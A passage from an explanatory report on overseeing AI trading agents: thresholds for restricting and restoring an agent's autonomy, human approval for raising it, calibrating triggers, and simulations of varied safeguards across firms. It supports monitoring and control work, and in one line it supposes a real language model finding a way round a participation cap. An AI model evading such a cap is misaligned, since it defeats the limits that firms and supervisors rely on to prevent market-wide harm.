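The result does not apply to checks made before execution. Suppose the bank holds every large payment for ten minutes, and a separate check catches 95% of the wrong ones before they are released. Errors then get through once in 20,000 days, and the yearly chance of one falls to 1.2%. Nagaraj and Lee classify confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention, because they change what the agent can do. Many people would call the ten-minute check monitoring, so the practical conclusion is only that checks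 on an irreversible action have to come before the action takes effect.

The hold on a payment must also last longer than the time needed to detect a problem and react to it. If a check takes 15 minutes, a ten-minute hold releases the payment before the check is finished. Because correct payments have to wait too, a bank would probably hold only the large ones. For trades, a hard limit at the point where orders leave the firm gives the same protection without a delay, because it prevents the agent from sending an oversized order.

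### Giving autonomy back

Using the same threshold to restrict and restore an agent causes repeated switching when the signal fluctuates around it. If the threshold is 2.4% and the estimated probability of a fault moves between 2.2% and 2.6% every few minutes, the agent keeps losing and regaining its powers. Each change may also cost money. If every switch makes the fallback undo £5 million of hedges at a cost of 0.1%, 20 switches a day cost £100,000.

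Engineers have long faced this problem in robots and vehicles where a simple, proven controller takes over from a more capable one. Their usual remedy is to leave a gap between the two thresholds. The firm might restrict the agent when the estimate rises above 2.4% and lift the restriction only when it falls below 1%. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the estimate can move by at most 0.2 percentage points a minute, crossing a gap of 1.4 points takes at least seven minutes.

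A threshold can also be a distance from a limit. Under *SOTER* (2018), a framework for robots, the safe controller takes over when the system could fail within two check intervals, which leaves one interval to notice the danger and one to act. If an agent can sell £400,000 of bonds a minute and is checked once a minute, the safe controller would take over when £800,000 of the agent's limit remains. The agent should get control back only when at least £1.2 million remains, so that it can sell for at least a minute before reaching the threshold again.

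#### Minimum holding times

News can instantly move a market signal across any gap between thresholds, so a firm also needs a minimum holding time between switches. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that rapid switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. The backup controller therefore stays in charge until the system has settled.

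The firm has to decide when to start timing the wait before it lifts a restriction on an agent. A rule that lifts the restriction 30 minutes after it was imposed could do so during a brief lull. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) uses a stricter condition, which requires the risk to have stayed acceptable for a set time. If that time is 30 minutes and the signal crosses the threshold after 29, the count starts again.

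#### One level at a time

Restrictions on autonomy should take effect at once but be lifted gradually. *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for automated retail systems, can cut autonomy to zero immediately and restores it one level at a time. Each step up requires sustained good evidence, a fix for whatever caused the restriction, and a fresh check of the affected transactions. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), an agent's autonomy can be lowered without anyone's permission, but a person must authorise each increase.

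For example, a trading agent drops to the fixed-rule level at 10:00 because its price feed has failed. The feed recovers at 10:20, and staff check the orders that the agent placed on bad prices. After 30 quiet minutes, a manager moves the agent up to proposing trades for approval. The agent makes no decisions at the fixed-rule level, so a quiet period there is little evidence of how well it works, and the firm should run it in shadow during that time. The proposal level gives better evidence. By the earlier 3/n rule, the firm needs about 300 proposals without an error to show that the error rate is probably below 1%, which takes five hours at 60 proposals an hour.

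Staff capacity can also set the threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method that fits the number of interventions to a supervision budget. A desk that can review 15 of its agents' 300 hourly decisions would send the most doubtful 5% for review. This is sensible on ordinary days, but if 90 decisions in an hour were doubtful on a stressed day, raising the threshold to fit the budget would let 75 of them through unreviewed. The firm should lower the threshold on quiet days to use spare review capacity, but never raise it above the level of doubt at which intervention becomes worthwhile.

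### Thresholds that move with volatility

Markets reach a fixed threshold far more often in turbulent periods than in calm ones. Suppose a firm restricts its agent after a 4% daily fall in prices. If prices typically move by 1% a day and follow a bell curve, such a fall happens about once in 32,000 days. If the typical move rises to 3%, a 4% fall happens about once in 11 days. Real prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the difference between calm and turbulent periods remains large.

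*A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026) deals with the same problem in sampling market data by setting an initial threshold from the median activity in a recent window and then updating it. A firm could similarly set its price trigger at four times recent daily volatility, which gives 4% in the calm market and 12% in the turbulent one. *Be Water* (2026) simulates trend-following traders. The prices at which they close losing positions move further away as recent price swings grow, which is meant to stop small moves from setting off chains of forced sales.

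A trigger that scales with volatility may loosen because of the behaviour it should catch, since the agents' own selling also raises volatility. A firm's capital doesn't grow with volatility, so a 12% trigger won't protect a firm that a 6% fall would break. The firm can measure volatility over a window that ends the day before, cap the trigger, and keep a separate loss limit that never scales.

Any temporary loosening of a threshold should also have an end date. Citigroup widened a price control in March 2020 without setting one, and left it that way for over two years.

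### Calibrating from a handful of crises

Firms can measure false alarm rates fairly well because ordinary days are plentiful, but they have few events from which to estimate detection rates. If an event occurs about once every five years, 20 years of data will contain about four. A monitor that caught all four could still have a true detection rate as low as 47% (at 95% confidence). To show that it catches 99%, a firm would need about 300 events, or 1,500 years of data. The frequency of events is also uncertain, since four in 20 years is consistent with anything from one every two years to one every 18.

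#### Replaying the past

Historical replay runs the proposed rule over old data one day at a time, using only what the firm knew on each day. It should cover quiet periods as well as crises, or the firm will not see how often the signal rose and nothing followed. Replay gives a good estimate of false alarms in past conditions, but it cannot show how prices would have responded to the intervention or moved with many AI agents in the market.

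Setting thresholds from past crises also risks overfitting, which means choosing a rule that fits accidents of the past. If a worthless signal is high in a random fifth of all months, the chance that it was high in all four crisis months is 0.16%. But a firm that tries ten signals with ten thresholds and ten time windows has 1,000 candidates. If these were all worthless and independent, one or two on average would still match all four crises. To guard against this, the firm can choose the threshold using three crises and test it on the fourth, then repeat with a different crisis left out. It should also prefer a threshold whose neighbours work nearly as well, because if 2.4% works but 2.3% and 2.5% fail, the success is probably luck.

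*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) studied a similar problem in ecology, where researchers look for signs, such as rising variance, that an ecosystem is about to collapse. Ecologists, like financial firms, cannot rerun history to see how reliable a warning was, so the paper used models to estimate the errors. Common indicators had severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

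#### Simulating the missing crises

Simulations can generate hundreds of crises for testing thresholds, but the best threshold may depend on a detail of the simulation. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* tested many combinations of time and price settings against a burst of faulty orders. With time settings of 10,000 steps or more, a price limit and a trading halt worked about equally well, and with shorter ones the halt worked better. That dividing line was exactly the time after which the simulated market cancelled orders, so an exchange whose orders last for a different length of time should not copy the 10,000-step figure.

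A firm can reasonably use both methods, taking the false-alarm rate from real days and a rough detection rate from simulated crises. It should then check whether the chosen threshold still pays if the detection rate is 50%, if B is half the estimate, and if both are true. In the first example, either change alone still leaves the firm about 7 ahead over five years. With both, the justified intervention saves 10 on average while the false alarms cost 12.6, so the firm loses money unless it cuts its false-alarm rate below about 0.8% a day.

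#### Reviewing every trigger

Evidence from triggers is scarce, so the firm should record each one in full. *Assured autonomy* recommends logging the state of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason for the action. If the restricted agent keeps running in shadow mode, reviewers can also see what it would have done. Near misses, when a signal almost reached its threshold, provide more cases.

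One false alarm is a poor reason to loosen a threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, a firm should expect two or three a year. Seven or more would happen in only about 1.5% of years, so a count that high would suggest the true rate is above 1%.

Exchanges also have little evidence to guide how they calibrate their trading halts. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) reports that settings differed significantly between venues, even for the same instruments. In 2023 ESMA judged that new limits on daily price swings in energy derivatives were adequately calibrated, but Mondo Visione notes that the assessment covered a period without prolonged volatility.

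Under ESMA's draft standards of April 2025, exchanges would have to document their calibration method and review it at least once a year. They would consider volatility, liquidity and how often the halt had triggered in previous years. ESMA dropped a plan to make exchanges publish information on their triggers annually, after several respondents warned that the details could mislead investors or help manipulators. Exchanges would instead give regulators qualitative information, which leaves firms and researchers with less data for setting their own thresholds.

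## When many firms' safeguards act at once

A threshold that suits one firm can make a crisis worse if many other firms use it too. Restricted agents stop buying as well as selling, while automatic risk rules sell to whatever buyers remain. The most promising remedy is to vary the safeguards across firms so that they don't all take effect at once. The evidence for this remedy comes from simulations, although the problem has already occurred in real markets.

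### Ten market makers and ten funds

Market makers are dealers that stand ready to buy and sell throughout the day. In an invented example, ten of them use AI agents, each of which will buy up to £10 million of one company's bonds near the current price. Ten funds each have a rule to sell £6 million of the bonds when uncertainty is too high. All 20 firms calculate the same uncertainty score, from 0 to 100, using the same prices and news.

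Suppose every firm acts at a score of 60. At 59, the market makers could buy £100 million of bonds and no fund wants to sell. At 60, the market makers' agents lose the power to trade without approval, so they stop quoting, and the funds want to sell £60 million of bonds with no market maker buying.

Now suppose the thresholds run from 50 to 95 in steps of five, with one market maker and one fund at each.

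| Score | Identical thresholds: sales | Identical thresholds: buying capacity | Varied thresholds: sales | Varied thresholds: buying capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | £0 | £100m | £12m | £80m |
| 62 | £60m | £0 | £18m | £70m |
| 82 | £60m | £0 | £42m | £30m |

Varied thresholds also limit the feedback loop in which sales raise uncertainty and trigger more sales. If every £10 million of sales adds two points to the score, sales by the first three funds raise it from 62 to 65.6. A fourth fund then sells, which raises it to 66.8. The next threshold is 70, so the selling stops.

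This protection has drawbacks. At a score of 55, two funds sell when they would have waited under the common threshold, and other firms act later than they would like. Varied thresholds also fail if the shock is big enough. At a score of 82, the funds want to sell £12 million more than the remaining market makers will buy.

#### Withdrawals in 2010 and 2016

Something like this happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. After the futures market paused, liquidity providers' trading systems also paused in reaction to the price moves, according to SIFMA (2020), a US securities industry body. Market makers feared a broader problem, so they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or offered to trade less, and some withdrew completely. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the official finding that many firms had their own versions of a trading pause, based on different combinations of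 signals. A fall of about 5% in under five minutes, like the score of 82 in the example, may have been too large for that variation to help.

BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) lists stop-loss orders among the causes of the sterling crash of October 2016. These orders sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Some firms also temporarily stopped making markets. Bank Underground's *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018) suggests they did so partly because some of the staff on duty at that hour had lower risk limits, but adds that it is hard to know how much weight to give each explanation.

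AI systems could withdraw together even without a common score. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) describes how one system withdraws and moves the price, and others treat the move as information and follow. Danielsson also expects AI to lower the threshold at which firms act, which could bring their exits closer together. The same systems could steady a market if they judged a shock to be mild, since they would then profit from holding their positions or buying.

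### The lesson of value-at-risk limits

Economists studied a similar problem in bank regulation long before AI agents existed. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the loss at that 1% threshold is about 2.3 times the typical daily move. A bank with a value-at-risk limit of £23 million can hold £1 billion of shares when they typically move by 1% a day, but only £500 million when they move by 2%.

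Suppose a bank holds £1 billion of an asset and must keep its loss from a typical price move within £10 million. If the typical move rises to 2%, the bank can hold only £500 million and must sell the rest. One bank can do this without much trouble. But if ten banks have the same holding and limit, and estimate volatility from the same recent prices, they must sell £5 billion together. If their sales raise the typical move to 2.5%, each bank can hold only £400 million, so the ten have to sell another £1 billion.

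Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without such a limit. With it, prices and liquidity were lower and volatility was higher, especially in a crisis. The limit fails in this way because it treats volatility as independent of what traders do, when their own sales help cause it. An earlier version, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin), found that widespread use of such limits made price troughs deeper and longer.

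In a related model, however, Zigrand and Danielsson, in *What happens when you regulate risk?*, found that risk limits made one form of systemic crisis less likely, although they also made price falls larger and reduced liquidity. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, found that value-at-risk limits could either raise or lower the volatility of shares. An uncertainty trigger based on recent prices could have the same flaw as these limits, particularly if a regulator required every firm to use the same trigger.

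### Kohli's comparison of remedies

Kohli tested several remedies in the simulation of AI wealth managers, using the version in which agents manage 5% of the market. Kohli ran each one with the same underlying prices, clients and random events as the unprotected market, so differences in the results come from the remedy. Tail liquidation again means the rare market-wide fall that the agents cause. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

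| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation | Change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 points ± 0.22 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 points ± 0.26 |
| Execution spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 points ± 0.13 |
| Varied risk settings | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 points ± 0.28 |
| Participation cap | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 points ± 0.21 |
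| Last three combined | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 points ± 0.34 |

With varied risk settings, accounts differ in their volatility targets, the size of loss that makes them cut their holdings, and how much past data they use to estimate risk. This remedy alone achieves most of the improvement. Together, the last three remedies cut tail liquidation by 63%. They would cut it by about 76% if they worked independently, so they partly prevent the same sales.

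When a false pessimistic signal was sent to every provider at once, the three combined also cut the resulting fall from 1.22% to 0.64%, whereas adding providers had not helped.

#### How often the cap takes effect

A participation cap limits the share of market volume that a system or group of systems may trade in a period. Kohli's standard version takes effect when the agents' combined net trades reach 20% of a day's volume, and then limits them to 10%. Kohli also tested a tighter and a looser version.

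| Cap | Change in tail liquidation | Days on which the cap took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (starts at 10%, limits to 5%) | −59% ± 8 | 54.4% |
| Standard (starts at 20%, limits to 10%) | −35% ± 4 | 14.6% |
| Loose (starts at 30%, limits to 15%) | −27% ± 9 | 10.2% |
| Standard, with varied settings and slower execution | −63% ± 4 | 0.7% |

The tight cap achieves nearly as much as the combination, but it would restrict trading on about 136 of the 250 trading days in a year. In the combination, the standard cap takes effect on about two days a year, compared with 37 when used alone, because the other two remedies prevent most of the surges that would trigger it.

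The two-day figure depends on how strongly the agents act on their views. When Kohli made the views stronger, the combination still cut tail liquidation by 61%, but the cap took effect on 14.5% of days.

Someone has to add up trades across platforms to operate the cap. Kohli tested doing this with secure aggregation. With 10 million clients, the cap worked as well as it did with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise that hides individual trades made the cap take effect on an extra 23.4% of days, so it restricted a lot of ordinary trading.

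#### Why noise in the agents' views backfires

Adding a different random error to each agent's views, to make the agents less alike, made matters worse in Kohli's simulation. The errors mostly changed which shares an agent preferred, so clients paid for pointless switching between companies. With the largest errors, agents replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once. The automatic risk rules still made agents sell at the same time.

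Kohli also gives a reason why more varied views can deepen a market-wide fall. The argument relies on the square-root law of price impact, under which four times the sales have only twice the effect. Suppose all the agents dislike company A and like company B, so they have sold four units of A and bought four of B. A's price is two points too low and B's is two points too high, which leaves the average unchanged. If risk rules now make the agents sell one unit of each, A's price will be 2.24 points too low and B's 1.73 points too high, so the average falls by about 0.25 points. If the agents' views had varied enough to cancel out, both prices would have started at the right level, and the same sales would have lowered the average by one point.

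This effect may not hold in real markets, since it weakened when Kohli made price impact proportional to sales. It also describes the market as a whole, and individual shares can behave differently. Where agents held strong views, tailoring them more closely to each client reduced crowding in individual shares by 15% but raised market-wide liquidation by 17%. A supervisor worried about a single company's shares might therefore still want more varied views.

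#### Matching the remedy to the rule

Kohli then gave all the agents the same type of risk rule, in markets where they managed 10% of the shares.

| Rule that every agent follows | Varied settings | Execution over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce holdings when volatility rises | −65% ± 20 | −19% ± 14 |
| Halve holdings after a 15% loss | −8% ± 12 | −34% ± 17 |

Volatility rules respond mainly to turbulence that the agents did not cause and that they all see at once. Selling more slowly does not remove this turbulence, but giving the rules different settings spreads out the sales. In Kohli's basic version, each client's volatility target is proportional to the client's usual share of equities, so nearly all the rules trigger selling when market volatility passes about 20%, for cautious and adventurous clients alike.

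Loss rules already take effect at different points as the market falls because clients hold different proportions of shares. An account with 90% in shares loses 15% when the market falls by about 17%, but one with 60% in shares loses that much only after a 25% fall. When a loss rule takes effect, it sells half the holdings at once. Spreading the sale over several days gives buyers time to return, so the price falls less and fewer accounts reach their loss limits.

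Kohli's simplified algebra had suggested the opposite, that volatility rules need slower execution. It included only the volatility that agents create themselves and assumed that a sale's effect on the price never fades. Intuition is evidently unreliable here, so a firm should test its own combination of rules before choosing a remedy.

#### How far to trust the 63%

The combined remedies cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions. They also prevented a collapse that occurred in one of three unprotected markets when dealers pulled back sharply. In a replay of 2020, they reduced the extra fall caused by the agents from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, but with only three runs, the lower figure could be between about zero and five.

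All these tests are limited because the agents follow written rules, the market has only 20 large US shares, and no strategic traders take part. A real language model might find a way round a cap. The unprotected market is also unusually uniform, since nearly all its volatility rules share one starting point. Real firms' settings probably differ already, in which case deliberate variation would achieve less than 52%.

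### Arranging variation fairly

A supervisor could publish a range of thresholds, such as scores from 50 to 95, and have each firm privately draw its own at random, so that firms are less likely to sell at the same time. Competing firms then wouldn't need to meet to decide who sells first, which might break competition law and would reveal their selling plans to each other.

Random draws leave some firms with the same threshold. If ten firms each pick one of ten thresholds at random, they will use only six or seven different ones on average. A supervisor who collected the thresholds could ask a few firms to draw again, or assign thresholds directly. Assigning them would space them evenly, but it would make the supervisor responsible for which firms act late. Firms should avoid using a foundation model to choose their thresholds, since similar models might produce similar numbers.

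A firm that uses random settings can treat two identical clients differently. Suppose one client's portfolio is sold after a 9% loss and another's after 15%. If prices recover after a 12% loss, the first client has sold near the bottom, but if they keep falling, the second client loses more. The firm could make this fairer by redrawing the settings every few months and telling clients the range in advance. The whole range must stay within the loss the client has agreed to accept, so a client who will accept at most 15% could have a limit anywhere from 9% to 15%, but not 18%. The average limit would be 12%, so clients would on average sell somewhat earlier than under a common limit of 15%.

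Kohli argues that these rules still protect clients when the settings vary, because every client still has a risk limit. Kohli therefore wants supervisors to consider how the settings affect the whole market, as well as whether they suit each client.

#### Staggered sales

Firms can vary the timing of their sales as well as the trigger, as the conventional adviser in Kohli's simulation did with its staggered reviews. For large emergency sales, each firm could choose a random starting time and spread the orders over several days.

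The right period depends on the market. The six bond funds want to sell £180 million of bonds in a market that trades £60 million a day. Spread over five days, their sales would still make up 60% of daily volume. Keeping their sales to 20% would take 15 days, and a fund facing withdrawals or a margin call might not be able to wait that long.

#### Obligations to keep quoting

Regulators could also limit how far market makers withdraw. After the 2010 flash crash, a US advisory committee suggested incentives or rules to make market makers regularly offer prices "reasonably related to the market", according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee also discussed stronger rewards for quoting at peak times. Without the condition about price, a market maker could comply by offering to buy shares for one cent.

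A small obligation to keep buying can help if thresholds also vary. In the example with ten market makers, suppose each one whose trigger has fired must still buy £2 million of bonds. At a score of 82, total buying capacity rises from £30 million to £44 million, just enough to absorb the £42 million of sales. With identical thresholds, the obligation provides only £20 million against sales of £60 million.

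A larger obligation could bankrupt a market maker during a long fall in prices, or lead it to charge more on ordinary days. A firm would also need a fallback that can quote without the restricted AI agent, such as a simple program with a small maximum order size and a wide gap between its buying and selling prices.

### Slow sellers and front-runners

One objection is that slow sellers get worse prices. Danielsson cites the collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank escaped with small losses because they sold early. The two banks that reacted most slowly did far worse, with losses of $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.87 billion at Nomura. A bank that had voluntarily spread its sales over five days would have struggled to justify its losses to shareholders.

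A firm that sells faster than others gains at their expense. Suppose two funds each hold 100 worth of the same bonds. If both sell slowly, each gets 97, and if both sell immediately, each gets 92. If only one sells immediately, it gets 98 and the other gets 90. Each fund does better by selling immediately, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both sold slowly. In Kohli's simulation, slower execution raised clients' returns because every agent slowed down and none could choose to trade faster. Firms are therefore unlikely to adopt slower execution widely unless a rule applies to their competitors too. The rule would need an exception for firms that must raise cash immediately, and supervisors would have to stop other firms from claiming it.

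Slow selling also invites front-running, which here means selling before a predictable seller does. If traders know that a fund must sell £36 million of bonds a day until Friday, they can sell on Monday, pushing the price down, and profit by buying back at a lower price after the fund's later sales. Portfolio insurers were vulnerable in the same way in October 1987.

Funds can make front-running harder by randomising the size and timing of each order and keeping their thresholds secret. The starting level of a participation cap could also be random, perhaps between 15% and 25% of volume, so that agents have less reason to rush orders through just before it takes effect. Secrecy will not hide a very large seller for long, because others can see the price falling. Some who notice might help by buying from a seller they know is acting mechanically. Kohli's simulation cannot show whether such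 buying would outweigh the front-running.

### Why firms underinvest in protecting others

Nagaraj and Lee analyse firms' weak incentive to protect each other, using a model in which a cyber breach at one firm can spread to others. When deciding how much to spend on prevention, each firm counts its own expected losses, including those from breaches that spread to other firms and come back, but ignores the losses it passes on.

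The losses a firm ignores can be larger than those it counts. In one illustration, 200 firms have an average of six outgoing links each, and each link passes on 12% of the danger. For every unit of danger to itself, a typical firm creates 0.72 units for the firms it is directly linked to, about 0.52 for the firms they are linked to, and so on. The total averages about 2.5 units, excluding danger that returns to the first firm. The best level of prevention is proportional to the danger counted, so a firm that counts only the danger to itself chooses less than a third of the prevention that would be best for the group. Requiring each firm to meet the better level cut the group's expected harm by 39.1%. The parameters are invented, so only the direction of that result carries over to real firms.

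In this model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that coordination among firms would not help, and that authorities must either require a minimum or cut the links through which harm spreads. They would set a higher minimum for firms whose failure would affect more of the others.

The incentive problem should also apply to simultaneous selling, because a fund that sells slowly spares other investors a lower price but is not paid for it. The conclusion about coordination may not carry over, because Nagaraj and Lee derive the theorem for breaches that spread along fixed links, although they discuss synchronised selling and the withdrawal of quotes as applications of their cyber model. In a run, a firm's best choice often does depend on the others' choices, since staying is safe if most of them stay. Coordination could then help, for instance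 if market makers trusted each other to keep quoting.

Regulators also need to set a legal minimum more carefully for trading triggers than for cyber defences. If they required every firm to act at a score of 60 or lower, many would choose exactly 60 to avoid needless interruptions, and their triggers would fire together. The rule would have to cover how widely thresholds vary across firms, which no single firm can arrange or check.
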